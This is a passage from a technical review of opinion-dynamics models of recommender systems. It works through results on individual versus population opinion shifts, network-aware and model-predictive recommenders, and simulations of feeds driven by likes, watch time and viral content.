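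Half of these users drew an item that matched their prejudice, and their opinions did not move. The other half's opinions moved by 4/3 and crossed the midpoint, so the average individual shift is 2/3. The population shift is only 1/3, because the most efficient way to reach the same final distribution moves the same number of people half as far, without anyone changing sides.

Lanzetti and colleagues prove that the opinion distribution approaches this convolution for any prejudices and any content with a finite variance (Proposition 2). The distance between the two shrinks at least as fast as β raised to the number of steps. With α = 0.1, β = 0.7 and standard normal prejudices and content, this distance is at most 0.04 after ten steps.

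They use the normal case to compare the two kinds of shift exactly. The sum of two independent normal quantities is again normal, and the variances add. If prejudices and content are both standard normal, final opinions therefore have

standard deviation = √(η² + (1-η)²)

The type-2 Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations. Each user's shift is (1-η)(p - x₀). The difference p - x₀ has a variance of 2, so the typical individual shift (the root mean square) is √2 × (1-η). With the memory weight fixed at 0.7, different prejudice weights give:

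| Prejudice weight α | Anchoring share η | Final standard deviation | Population shift | Typical individual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.850 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.745 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.745 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When α = 0, every user ends up agreeing with her own random item. The distribution of opinions is unchanged, but a user's first opinion no longer gives information about her last one. When α = 0.30, content has no weight and nobody moves. Comparing an anonymous sample from the start with another from the end would give the same result in both cases. It would also show no difference between α = 0.10 and α = 0.20, although individual shifts are twice as large at 0.10.

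Lanzetti and colleagues say that individual and population behaviour align as the weight on content goes to zero, because both shifts also go to zero. But the ratio of the population shift to the typical individual shift does not go to one. In this example it stays below 71%, however strong the anchor.

The result that nothing changes when α = 0 also requires the content to have exactly the same distribution as the users' prejudices. Otherwise the opinion distribution turns into the content distribution, and a survey would detect the change. In an earlier simulation by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, prejudices were uniform between -1 and +1, and each passive user repeatedly received one fixed item drawn from a bell curve. The final opinions closely resembled the bell curve.

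### A new random item at every step

At T = 1 the system never repeats anything because it has reached a favourite. Every item is a fresh draw, and a user's opinion becomes a mixture of her prejudice and a fading memory of everything she has seen. Applying the update over and over gives, once the starting point has faded,

opinion = ηx₀ + (1-η) × weighted average of past items

where the newest item has weight 1-β, the one before it β(1-β), the one before that β²(1-β), and so on. For β = 0.8 the weights are 0.20, 0.16, 0.128 and downwards, and they add to 1.

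Averaging cancels out much of the variation in the content. The variance of the weighted average is the content variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is

(1-β)² × (1 + β² + β⁴ + ...) = (1-β)/(1+β)

For β = 0.8 this is one ninth. If α = 0 and both distributions are standard normal, the standard deviation of opinions then falls from 1 to one third, whereas it would stay at 1 if one item repeated forever. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, it falls to 0.44 if every item is new and to 0.745 if the first item repeats. The typical individual shift is also smaller when every item is new, at 0.72 instead of 0.94. Frequent exploration gives the whole population a similar mixture of content, so the distribution of opinions narrows.

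These users' opinions keep changing, unlike those of users whose system never explores. If α = 0, every user's long-run average opinion equals the average position of the content. Their opinions still differ at any moment because of what each user happens to have seen lately, and after another 10 or 20 steps different people will be at the edges of the distribution.

Proposition 3 shows that the weighted average of past items is "almost Gaussian", or close to a bell curve, even if the content distribution is far from Gaussian. The reasoning resembles the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution. Here, however, the newest item always keeps a weight of 1-β, which is small only for users with long memories. Katriel (2018), in *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric*, proved an upper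 bound on the resulting gap from a normal distribution, and this bound shrinks to zero as β approaches 1. Lanzetti and colleagues convert it into a bound on the Wasserstein distance.

This limit rules out very little at ordinary values of β. Suppose half the items are at -1 and half at +1. Before any averaging, this distribution is 0.54 away from the standard normal. At β = 0.8, combining Katriel's theorem with the inequality that Cao and Gong derive guarantees only that the standardised average is within 1.02 of the standard normal, and the raw content is already closer than that. The guarantee falls below 0.54 only when β reaches about 0.9999.

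The inequality that Lanzetti and colleagues print looks stronger because it omits a sixth root that the derivation requires on the term for the content's shape. As printed, it fails for the same two-point content at β = 0.5, where its upper bound on the distance is 0.136 but the actual distance is 0.154. The general conclusion still holds after the correction, since the gap still shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.

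For users with short memories, the distribution may not resemble a bell curve. Varjú (2016), in *Recent progress on Bernoulli convolutions*, surveys sums of this kind with random plus and minus signs. If α = 0 and β = 0.5, his results imply that opinions end up uniform between -1 and +1. If β is below 0.5, they occupy a Cantor set, a set of points with gaps at every scale. At β = 0.3, for example, the latest item has weight 0.7 and all earlier ones together have 0.3, so in the long run nobody holds an opinion between -0.4 and 0.4. A random feed then produces two separate groups, and users move from one to the other whenever the latest item is on the opposite side from the one before it.

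With longer memories, opinions can be much closer to a normal distribution than the guarantee implies. Lanzetti and colleagues simulate a population with α = 0, β = 0.8 and T = 3. The content clusters around -1 and +1, but after 100 steps the opinions are close to a single bell curve.

They also claim that with frequent exploration the final opinion distribution does not depend on the content distribution, but this can apply only to the shape of the opinion distribution. In their formulas, the average opinion is η times the average prejudice plus 1-η times the average position of the platform's items, and the variance of opinions rises with the variance of the content. If α = 0 and the items have an average position of 0.5, the users' opinions will eventually average 0.5 as well.

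### Simulations between the two extremes

For every other value of T, the system uses its rewards, and Lanzetti and colleagues rely on simulation. In their example, 5,000 users have prejudices spread evenly between 0 and 2, the content has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and α = 0.1, β = 0.7 and T = 5. After 50 steps, opinions have moved towards the content and form a slightly lopsided bell curve. Most users' opinions end up lower than they started, but some end up higher.

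The main simulations use prejudice weights α of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, memory weights from 0 to 1-α in steps of 0.1, and every T from 1 to 21. Prejudices are uniform between -2 and 2, and content is standard normal. For small α, the settings with the largest individual shifts have the smallest population shifts, and vice versa. This pattern weakens at α = 0.1 and disappears at α = 0.2.

The published maps show each shift as a fraction of its own maximum, so they cannot show how the two compare in size. The formulas for the two solvable cases fill this gap. The table gives their long-run averages for the same prejudices and content, with the content weight fixed at 0.2 (type-1 distances throughout):

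| α | β | Individual shift, new item every step | Population shift, new item every step | Individual shift, first item for ever | Population shift, first item for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In every row, ending exploration increases the individual shift and reduces the population shift. With no anchor, users of a system that repeats its first item move five times as far as the distribution does. At α = 0.2 they still move 1.6 times as far, so some of the mismatch remains even where the opposite pattern has disappeared from the maps.

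The pattern disappears partly because of how much weight content has. At α = 0.2, content has no weight when β reaches 0.8, so both shifts fall to zero on that side of the map. At α = 0, content determines the long-run opinion for every β below 1, and the main things that vary are how often the system explores and how much users remember.

Lanzetti and colleagues also find that, for weakly anchored users, settings with similar values of β^(T-1) behave alike. This quantity is the share of an unanchored user's distance from an item that remains after the T-1 repeats between two trials. About an eighth of the distance remains with β = 0.5 and a trial every four steps, or with β = 0.9 and a trial every 21 steps. In both cases, the user has moved so close to the current item by the next trial that a random draw will rarely land closer.

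An early item can therefore become almost impossible to replace even though the system keeps exploring. This would explain why, in their simulations with the setting of the 5,000-user illustration, the final distribution is already close to the formula for infinite T when T is fairly small, especially when β is small.

Each run contains 20 exploration cycles, so it lasts 20 steps at T = 1 and 420 steps at T = 21. At β = 0.9, 12% of the initial gap remains after 20 steps, so some of the differences at high β and small T may come from the shorter runs rather than from more frequent exploration.

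### How much of the shift comes from personalisation

Neither of the cases that Lanzetti and colleagues solve involves personalisation, although they present their results as effects of personalised recommendation. If T is infinite, the system never explores and repeats its first random item however poor the reward. If T = 1, it ignores rewards, and the reward function appears in neither formula. A newspaper that assigned each subscriber a columnist at random and delivered that column every day would have the same effect as the system with infinite T.

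In this model, a system that personalised perfectly would not change opinions. If it always showed an item that exactly matched the user's opinion, the first update would give αx₀ + βx₀ + γx₀, which is x₀. The user would stay at her prejudice and the platform would collect the highest possible reward at every step. Rossi and colleagues found the opposite relation between engagement and distortion, because their aggregator has no moderate articles to offer and their click rule favours the extreme on the user's own side.

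Partial success at personalisation also tends to undo individual shifts. The earlier user with a prejudice of 0.50, for example, settles at -0.10 if she is shown the item at -0.40 for long enough. To replace that item, a new one must lie less than 0.30 from her opinion, between -0.40 and 0.20. Every position in that range is closer to her prejudice than -0.40 is, so her next resting point will be closer too. The same holds for any anchored user who has settled, because her prejudice keeps her opinion some distance from a poorly fitting item, and a new item can replace it by falling within that distance.

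An unanchored user (α = 0), however, ends up agreeing fully with the item, so its reward approaches the maximum and trials of other items almost never beat it. The contrast between individual and population shift is sharpest when α = 0 and exploration is rare, and in that case the system has therefore stopped learning anything about the user's original opinion.

The contrast may still be right, since real recommenders may well settle on early guesses, and the arithmetic of individual and population shifts holds for any source of influence. But the evidence on systems that both optimise and explore consists of simulations with one selection rule, users who all have the same weights, and a few choices of prejudices and content. In their summary, Lanzetti and colleagues acknowledge that their recommender is oversimplified, that opinion change needs a more nuanced model, and that they have too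 little data to validate the findings.

In other models, the outcome of exploitation depends more on the user. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a single parameter sets the balance between exploration and exploitation. When it is set to pure exploitation, the system also repeats one type of item until the user prefers it to all others. The user's initial preferences help determine which type that is, whereas in the case that Lanzetti and colleagues solve, the repeated item is determined by chance.

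## Users who also influence one another: results from control theory

Neither founding model includes influence between users. Control engineers have since added it by returning to the original Friedkin-Johnsen setting, a group of people who influence one another, and making the recommender a member of the group. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, study such a recommender, which shows every user the same item at each step. They measure opinions and positions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

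### The recommender as a member of the network

In the network model, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of her prejudice, her own current opinion and the current opinions of the people she listens to. The recommender's "opinion" is the position of the item it shows. Other members' opinions follow from the equation, but the platform can set this one freely at every step, which makes it what engineers call a control input. The update for user i is

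xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢxᵢ(0) + βᵢxᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + γᵢp(t)

where the sum runs over the other users and wᵢⱼ is the weight that user i gives to user j. Each user's weights add to 1. The position p has no subscript because everyone sees the same item. Without social ties, this is the one-user update again.

If the item never changes, opinions settle at a single resting point, provided that every user either has some prejudice weight or listens, directly or through a chain of others, to someone who has. At that point

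xᵢ* = bᵢ + cᵢp

Here bᵢ is the contribution of everyone's prejudices, and cᵢ is the total weight of the feed in the user's settled opinion, including what reaches her through other people. For a user without friends, cᵢ is 1-η.

A feed can therefore influence someone who never opens the app. Suppose Ann has the weights α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.4, and no other user influences her. The feed's weight in her settled opinion is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Her friend Bea has the same prejudice and memory weights but gives the remaining 0.4 to Ann instead of the feed. The feed's weight in Bea's settled opinion is 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.44.

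### How far a recommender could steer

Sprenger and colleagues also ask what a propagandist could do with such a system. Since cᵢ is never negative, a user's opinion settles at its lowest value, bᵢ, if the feed always shows position 0, and at its highest, bᵢ + cᵢ, if it always shows position 1. Her opinion can settle anywhere in this range, and the width of the range, cᵢ, measures how open she is to manipulation.

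Suppose two users have no social tie, and their prejudices are 0 and 1. Both have the same weights as Ann, with 0.2 on prejudice and half of the remaining influence coming from the feed. The first user's opinion can end up anywhere between 0 and 0.67, and the second's anywhere between 0.33 and 1.

When all users see the same item, some outcomes within these bounds are unreachable, contrary to the paper's proposition. One number, p, determines both opinions, so the reachable pairs lie on a line where the second user's final opinion is exactly 0.33 above the first's. A propagandist could not bring both users to 0.5, although 0.5 is within both ranges.

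The bounds exist because prejudices never fade. Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues (2026), in *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics*, study a planner who pays for advertising or outreach in a model without permanent prejudices. In each round, the planner moves every user some fraction of the way towards a target, and the users then average their opinions with their neighbours'. The next round starts from the resulting opinions, so steady effort brings everyone to the target. With a limited budget C and enough rounds, the largest remaining distance from the target is guaranteed to be at most e^(-C/S) times the initial one, where S is the sum of 1/h over all users and h is a user's susceptibility to the planner. Each further 0.69 × S of budget, approximately, halves this bound. The planner can learn the susceptibilities along the way, but Paul and colleagues assume that it knows the network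 and can observe opinions.

### Showing everyone the average opinion

The recommenders that Sprenger and colleagues design have no target opinion and only maximise engagement. Users prefer content close to their own views, and the loss that the system minimises is the sum of squared distances

θ = Σᵢ (xᵢ - p)²

The paper treats 1-θ as the probability that users engage, but in a network this value can be negative. For example, if 20 users are evenly split between opinions 0 and 1, even the best single item gives θ = 5, so 1-θ = -4. Dividing θ by the number of users fixes this without changing which item is best, so the results about opinions are unaffected.

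The first design is called model-free because it uses only the current opinions and no model of how they change. At each step it shows the item with the smallest loss, which is the one that matches the average opinion. This has the same effect as dividing each feed user's content weight equally among all users, herself included, so the closed loop is another Friedkin-Johnsen network and opinions converge (Theorem 3.1).

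For the two users at 0 and 1, the average is always 0.5. The first user's opinion goes from 0 to 0.20, 0.28 and 0.31, and settles at 0.33. The second user's falls to 0.67. Other feeds give:

| Feed | First user | Second user | Distance between them | Final loss θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average, to both | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Always 0, to both | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Always 1, to both | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
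| Each user's own opinion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Maximising engagement usually pushed the reader towards an extreme in the one-user model, but here it brings two opposed users closer together. Engagement rises as they converge because an item between their opinions suits both better. Sprenger and colleagues prove that with either of their designs, no user settles outside the range of the initial opinions (Lemma 3.4).

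The table also shows that the users converge because they share a feed. A feed that always shows 0 narrows the distance between them just as much as one that shows the average. The engagement rule determines where the pair ends up. Suppose the system still shows everyone the same item, but users click by the rule of Rossi and colleagues, which favours extreme content on the user's own side. On the scale from -1 to +1, the two users have prejudices of -0.4 and 0.8, with the same weights as before. Their average opinion is positive, so position +1 gets the most clicks, and they settle at 0.53 and 0.93. They end up a third as far apart as they started, but both have moved towards +1.

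A shared feed can also move people's opinions apart if it reaches them unequally. If two friends agree but only one uses the platform, a feed that reflects other users' views may draw her opinion away from her friend's.

### Planning ahead

The second design uses model predictive control, a standard engineering method for systems whose behaviour one can forecast. It knows every weight in the network and works as follows:

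1. It calculates which constant item would give the smallest loss once opinions have settled. The resulting resting point is its goal.
2. At each step, it looks for the sequence of items with the smallest total loss over the next T steps, among those that bring opinions to the goal by the end.
3. It shows the first item of that sequence, observes the new opinions and plans again.

Sprenger and colleagues prove that opinions converge to the goal if the first plan is feasible (Theorem 3.3). That plan is not strictly feasible for the two users above, because no feed can bring the distance between them to exactly one third in a finite number of steps, but with a horizon of 50 steps the remaining error would be negligible.

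The constant item in step 1 is also an average of the users' settled opinions, but user i has weight 1-cᵢ, so the users whom the feed influences least count the most. The system does better by moving flexible users towards stubborn ones than by continuing to show stubborn users content they dislike.

Suppose one user holds an opinion of 1 and never changes it, while another has a prejudice of 0 and the same weights as before. Neither user influences the other. A feed that shows the average settles at 0.75 and brings the flexible user's opinion to 0.50. The planner settles on 0.90 and brings her opinion to 0.60, which reduces the loss from 0.125 to 0.10.

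In general, the two designs lead to the same opinions only if, once the average-showing feed has settled, the users' opinions are uncorrelated with the feed's weights cᵢ. Theorem 3.5 in the paper gives a different condition, which depends on the initial opinions. That condition can't be right as printed, because the pair in this example satisfies it and the two designs still lead to different opinions.

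The paper's example of a drastic shift has six users. Five start with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and have prejudice weights below 0.1. The sixth is a radical with a fixed opinion of 0 who has no direct influence on the others. Both designs still draw the other five towards him, because the recommender counts his opinion when it chooses the shared item. The planner's final loss is 57% lower than that of the average-showing design, and the planner shifts opinions 24.9% more on average.

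This result depends partly on squaring the distances, which gives one very dissatisfied user a large effect on the loss. If the loss used plain distances, the design without foresight would show the median opinion, initially between 0.67 and 0.68, however far away the radical was. Plain distances would not restrain the planner, though. For the stubborn and flexible pair, it would show position 1 outright and bring the flexible user to 0.67.

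Sprenger and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of random networks, each with 20 users and 25% to 100% of all possible ties. The planner had a lower loss in every run, but usually only slightly. Since no platform knows its users' weights exactly, the researchers expect the simpler design to do better in practice.

They compared final opinions with those the same users would have reached without a recommender. In the sparsest networks, the average shift was only 0.5%, but the largest was over 92.5% with the planner and 91.6% with the design that showed the average. Shifts were much smaller in denser networks.

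These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would otherwise have held, so they exaggerate changes near the bottom of the scale. A shift from 0.02 to 0.0385 counts as 92.5%, while a shift from 0.90 to 0.60 counts as only 33%. The simulations show that the average change can be small even when a few people's opinions change by a large percentage, but we can't tell from the maximum whether anyone moved far along the scale.

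### One item for everyone

A television channel broadcasts one item at a time to all its viewers. Sprenger and colleagues argue that their model also fits social media, because platforms cannot model each user separately and so group similar users into pools that get the same recommendations. That claim is hard to reconcile with the usual practice of scoring items separately for each user. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, the standard design now computes these scores with two neural networks, one that turns each user into a list of numbers and one that does the same for each item. The score is the similarity of the two lists.

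The main result does not hold for personal feeds. As in the population model, a system that shows each user exactly her own opinion earns a perfect score and changes nobody's opinion, so the two users in the last row of the table stay as far apart as they began. The shared-feed model is therefore more informative about broadcasters, front pages and trending lists than about personalised timelines.

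### Learning the network from clicks

Both designs also require knowing every user's current opinion. Sprenger and colleagues assume a platform can estimate this from clicks and comments. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drop both this assumption and the shared feed in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*. Their recommender gives each user a personal position between -1 and +1 and observes only clicks once it is running.

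It balances two aims, a high click-through rate and a low "polarisation cost", which despite its name measures radicalisation. In the simulations, this cost is zero for opinions between -0.5 and 0.5, and outside that range it grows with the square of the distance from the nearest limit.

Online feedback optimisation is a method for improving a running system without a full model of it. The recommender keeps the positions fixed until opinions have roughly settled, estimates how a small change in each position would affect the two aims, and adjusts all positions slightly in the better direction. For this it needs three estimates:

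- **Opinions and clicking behaviour.** One set of neural networks infers each user's opinion from her click-through rate and the positions on show. Another predicts how often she would click on a given position.
- **Sensitivities.** These are numbers that describe how much user i's settled opinion changes when the position shown to user j changes. A Kalman filter, which updates an estimate each time a noisy measurement arrives, infers them from past changes. The recommender adds small random variations to the feed early on so that there is something to learn from.
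- **Gradients.** The system calculates the effect of small changes on clicks by trying them out on its learned model of clicking, not on the users.

The recommender accounts for the network through the sensitivities. Bea has no feed, but her opinion changes with what the system shows Ann. A network-aware system could take this effect into account when choosing Ann's content, while one that ignored social ties would treat Bea's opinion as outside its influence.

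The feed converges only approximately. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a limit on its average distance from a point where no small adjustment would help. The limit grows with the estimation errors and the random variations, and it does not shrink to zero over time. Such a point may also be only locally optimal, so a very different set of positions could be better.

They tested the design on 15 simulated users, in 50 runs of 25,000 steps each. Users with extreme initial opinions had stronger anchors. Eight users clicked according to the rule of Rossi and colleagues, and the other seven preferred positions close to their own opinion, whether moderate or extreme. The network-aware recommender achieved about 1.3% more engagement and a 9.3% lower polarisation cost than a version that treated each user as isolated.

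Knowing the network may not account for all of this gain, because the full version also learns how strongly each user responds to her own feed, while the simpler version uses a fixed guess. A fairer comparison would let both versions learn these individual responses and only the full version learn the effects between users.

Giving more weight to the polarisation penalty reduced polarisation with little loss of clicks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute the small loss to users who enjoy moderate content, and expect that engagement would fall further if everybody preferred extreme content.

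The preparation would be difficult on a real platform. To train the networks that infer opinions, the system shows each user 100 items with the same randomly chosen position and then asks for her opinion. The simulations use 500 such rounds, 375 for training and 125 for testing, so each user sees 50,000 items before the recommender starts. The number of sensitivities also grows with the square of the number of users, from 225 for 15 users to a trillion for a million.

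### When engagement counts for too much

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) also gives each user a personal feed, and allows for several related topics. It measures engagement by the product of opinion and position, as in the click rule of Rossi and colleagues. The system weighs engagement against penalties for extreme opinions, departures from where opinions would settle without a feed, strong recommendations, and differences between neighbours' feeds.

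For one user and one topic, with a prejudice of zero, the loss at each moment is

qx² - kxp + rp²

where k is the weight on engagement, r the weight on strong recommendations, and q the combined weight on extreme opinions and departures. For a given opinion x, the position with the smallest loss is p = kx/(2r). Substituting it gives

(q - k²/(4r))x²

The loss rises as the user becomes more extreme if the bracket is positive, and falls if it is negative. In the positive case, the best feed keeps opinions stable. A safe design therefore requires q > k²/(4r), so a platform that doubles the weight on engagement (k) needs four times the protection (q). The general result for networks has the same form (Lemma 3).

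In one of their examples, with a single user and two topics, the two sides of the condition are equal. The best feed then always shows the user opinions more than twice as extreme as her current ones, in the same direction. Her opinions grow without limit while the loss stays at zero, so the objective does not penalize the feed. In another example, no best feed exists, because for every feed there is a slightly better one. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, a companion paper by Mariano and Frasca (2026), distinguishes five such failures.

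Opinions can grow without limit in this model only because its opinion scale is unbounded and it allows arbitrarily extreme items. On a bounded scale, the same incentive would push users towards the most extreme content available, as it did in the one-user model. Friends have a moderating influence in the equations, but they don't remove the incentive.

The method also requires visible opinions and a known network. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) partly relaxes the first requirement. In a simulation with 20 users in three groups, the recommender chooses items for each group using only the opinions of that group and the groups directly connected to it. Opinions settle at the same point as with full information, but by a different path. Calculating that point still requires data about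 all three groups.

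## Simulations with many users, likes, watch time and viral content

Control theorists keep their equations simple enough to prove where opinions settle, so they leave out much of what happens on a social media platform. Simulations can include likes, watch time and posts that go viral, but their results hold only for the settings that someone has tried.

### Timelines made of friends' posts

In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha (2019) simulated 100,000 users in a network of friends. Each user holds one of two opinions, A or B. When a user becomes active, she posts her opinion to all her friends and then reads her timeline, which shows at most 20 of the posts waiting for her. If 30% of the posts she sees favour A, she adopts A with probability 0.3, whatever she believed before.

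The platform fills the timeline in one of four ways: at random, oldest posts first, newest posts first, or posts that agree with the user first. If the population starts evenly divided, the overall shares stay close to 50–50 under all four. If only 20% of users start with opinion A, the shares still change little under the first three, but showing agreeing posts first cuts the minority to between 6% and 9% after 500 steps, depending on the type of network.

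Suppose each user has 30 posts available, 6 for A and 24 for B. With preference sorting, a supporter of A sees all 6 posts for A and 14 for B, so she switches with probability 0.7. A supporter of B sees 20 posts for B and cannot switch. With random sorting, supporters of A would switch with probability 0.8 and supporters of B with probability 0.2, but B has four times as many supporters, so on average equal numbers would switch each way. The same happens under preference sorting when the population is evenly divided, because the platform then hides the same number of posts from each side.

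Friends can cluster heavily by opinion even when the total support for each opinion stays stable. In networks where a person's friends tend to know one another, and where 20% of users started with opinion A, neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of A supporters became about 100 times as common as in the initial random arrangement. Perra and Rocha call this polarisation, although nobody can become more extreme in a model with two opinions. People who copy their friends form clusters even without personalisation. With timelines of only five posts, random and newest-first sorting produced more clustering than preference sorting, which kept showing local minorities the few posts that agreed with them.

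In a further test, the platform replaced some posts in every timeline with posts for A. When it replaced 10% of them, A grew from 20% of users to a majority within about 150 steps, and almost everyone held it by step 500. A spread fastest with random sorting and slowest with oldest-first sorting. When the platform replaced only 5% of posts, preference sorting also slowed the spread, because clusters of B supporters shielded their members from A's influence.

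The takeover is complete because the update rule gives users no prejudice to return to, and once everyone holds A, nobody posts B. With the Friedkin-Johnsen update, replacing 10% of a neutral feed with articles at +1 would raise a user's average opinion by 0.1 × (1-η), or 0.05 if η is one half, however long the nudging lasted. In the 2018 preprint of the paper, Perra and Rocha acknowledge that real users resist change and may unfollow friends who disagree with them. They also suggest that later models should account for the popularity of posts.

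### A feed that learns from likes and watch time

Davidson and Ye, in *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, include popularity in a model of an endless video feed like TikTok's. At each step, each user sees one video from a fixed set. The videos' positions are evenly spaced from -1 to +1. The model has no friendships between users, so they affect one another only through the popularity of videos.

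A user may like the video, dislike it or do nothing. Each reaction has a payoff that depends on the distance d between her opinion and the video's position:

- like: ½ + ½cos(1.5d)
- dislike: ½ - ½cos(1.5d)
- no reaction: ½ - ½cos(3d)

She chooses each reaction with a probability proportional to e^(9 × payoff). Economists call such behaviour boundedly rational, since she usually picks the best option but sometimes makes a mistake. The formula gives these probabilities:

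| Distance | Like | No reaction | Dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 48.9% | 50.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 1.6% | 97.6% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 13.2% | 86.5% |

Watch time follows a different rule. The share of the video that she watches is

w = 1/(1 + e^(-5 × opinion × position))

Likes therefore reward videos close to the user's opinion, while watch time rewards extreme videos on her side. These two versions of confirmation bias are the same when articles can only be at -1 or +1.

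Watch time also determines how far the video moves her:

next opinion = 0.1 × prejudice + 0.9 × [w × content + (1-w) × current opinion]

This is the familiar update with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9w and β = 0.9(1-w). Take a user whose opinion and prejudice are both 0.2, and show her a video at 0.5. She watches 62% of it, and her next opinion is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.2) ≈ 0.37

She would watch only 38% of a video at -0.5, which would move her opinion to -0.04. If the feed is equally likely to show her either video, her expected next opinion is 0.17, compared with 0.11 if she watched half of each. Confirmation bias therefore also affects what persuades users, unlike in the founding models.

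The recommender gives every video a score for each user, based on three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the share of its past showings to her that she liked
- a watch-time score, which is 0.5 if she watched a quarter of it on average and 0.92 if she watched half
- its popularity, meaning its share of all likes from all users over the last δ steps

The score is the average of the first two numbers, multiplied by 1-ω, plus ω times the popularity. With ω = 0 the feed is purely personal, and with ω = 1 each video gets the same score for every user.

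The system chooses videos by softmax selection, showing each with a probability proportional to e^(κ × score), where κ is the sharpness. Raising κ shifts the system from exploration to exploitation. Suppose there are 21 equally popular videos, ω is 0.5, and the user has seen and liked only the video at 0.5. If unseen videos count as unwatched, the chance that she gets the same video again is 11% at κ = 2, 58% at κ = 7, 97% at κ = 14 and 99.6% at κ = 18.

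### The effect of sharper selection

Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 steps and repeated each setting 50 times. They used two starting populations. The neutral one has a single peak at 0 and a standard deviation of 0.378. The other represents a society that is already polarised, with two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.524. This polarisation is fairly mild, since opinions spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of 0.577.

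They measured polarisation as the average distance from the population's mean opinion, and radicalisation as the average squared opinion. They reported the percentage change in both between the first and last steps.

With 21 positions, ω = 0.5 and δ = 5, users liked and watched more as κ rose from 2 to 20. The neutral population also became more polarised (by 34% at high sharpness) and more radical (by 69%). In the two-peaked population, both measures fell at every κ. Davidson and Ye conclude that recommenders endanger neutral populations more than divided ones.

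The different starting points may explain much of this contrast. A 69% increase takes the neutral population's average squared opinion from 0.143 to about 0.24, still below the 0.275 where the two-peaked population began. A very sharp system tends to repeat whatever a user happened to like early on, and the available videos are spread evenly over the scale. Together, these would widen a narrow distribution of opinions and could narrow a wide one. Opinions move towards the content distribution in a similar way when Lanzetti and colleagues' system repeats its first item.

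The increase also depends on users being easy to persuade. When Davidson and Ye raised the prejudice weight from 0.1 to 0.8, polarisation and radicalisation fell in both populations at every κ. They describe the results for these stubborn users as broadly similar, but in the neutral population the effect reversed.

At κ = 14, one video went viral in some runs but not in others, so the average result mixes two quite different outcomes. In the run that Davidson and Ye present in their conference abstract, the viral video was at 0.1. It reached every user's feed from about step 800 and finished with over 100,000 more likes than any other video. Most opinions in that run ended up between 0 and 0.2.

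### From two positions to a hundred

The founding models differ in the range of content, and Davidson and Ye could vary this directly. They kept κ at 7, ω at 0.5 and δ at 5, and changed the number of positions:

| Positions available | What users see | Polarisation and radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | only extreme videos | rise sharply in both populations |
| 3, 5, 7 or 9 | mostly the neutral video, which goes viral | fall substantially |
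| 4, 6 or 8 | often one viral video away from the midpoint | fall, but usually less |
| 11 or more | videos close to their own opinions | change little |

With two positions, users liked and watched more than 90% of what they saw. Adding a neutral video reversed the effect on opinions. At 11 positions, the neutral video was still the most popular but received only 21% of all likes. The last row is approximate because the neutral population became more polarised in extended runs with up to 101 positions.

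The two-position result agrees with that of Rossi and colleagues, but some of the radicalisation comes from the users' own watching habits. A user at 0.2 who watches a fully supportive video moves to 0.73. She then watches less than 3% of a fully hostile one, which brings her back only to 0.63. Even if the recommender chose between these two extremes at random, her opinion would therefore spend most of its time far from the middle, whereas the reader in Rossi and colleagues' model becomes milder in a random feed. Davidson and Ye compare final opinions with initial ones, not with those under a random feed, so their figures combine the effect of watching habits with that of the recommender.

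### When one video takes over

Davidson and Ye next varied ω, the weight of popularity, with 11 positions and κ = 7. Below ω = 0.5, polarisation and radicalisation rose, especially in the neutral population. Above 0.5, a neutral or nearly neutral video went viral and both measures fell substantially. The average watch time approached 50% while the number of likes increased, so the viral video would be good for a platform that measured success by likes but not for one that measured it by watch time.

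The recommender's memory also matters. If it counts only the likes from the latest step (δ = 1), it quickly settles on whichever video happens to be leading, as long as popularity has some weight. With a longer memory, a brief lead has less effect, and ω must be higher for any video to dominate.

Davidson and Ye leave a formula for these thresholds to future work, but a rough calculation comes close to them. Suppose m positions suit the users equally well, so that only popularity separates them. One video has a share s of recent likes, and each of its rivals has a share r. Softmax selection shows the leader e^(κω(s-r)) times as often as each rival, and the leader can keep its share only if that factor is at least s/r. Some value of s satisfies this condition once κω reaches about 3.2 for m = 4, or about 3.6 for m = 5.

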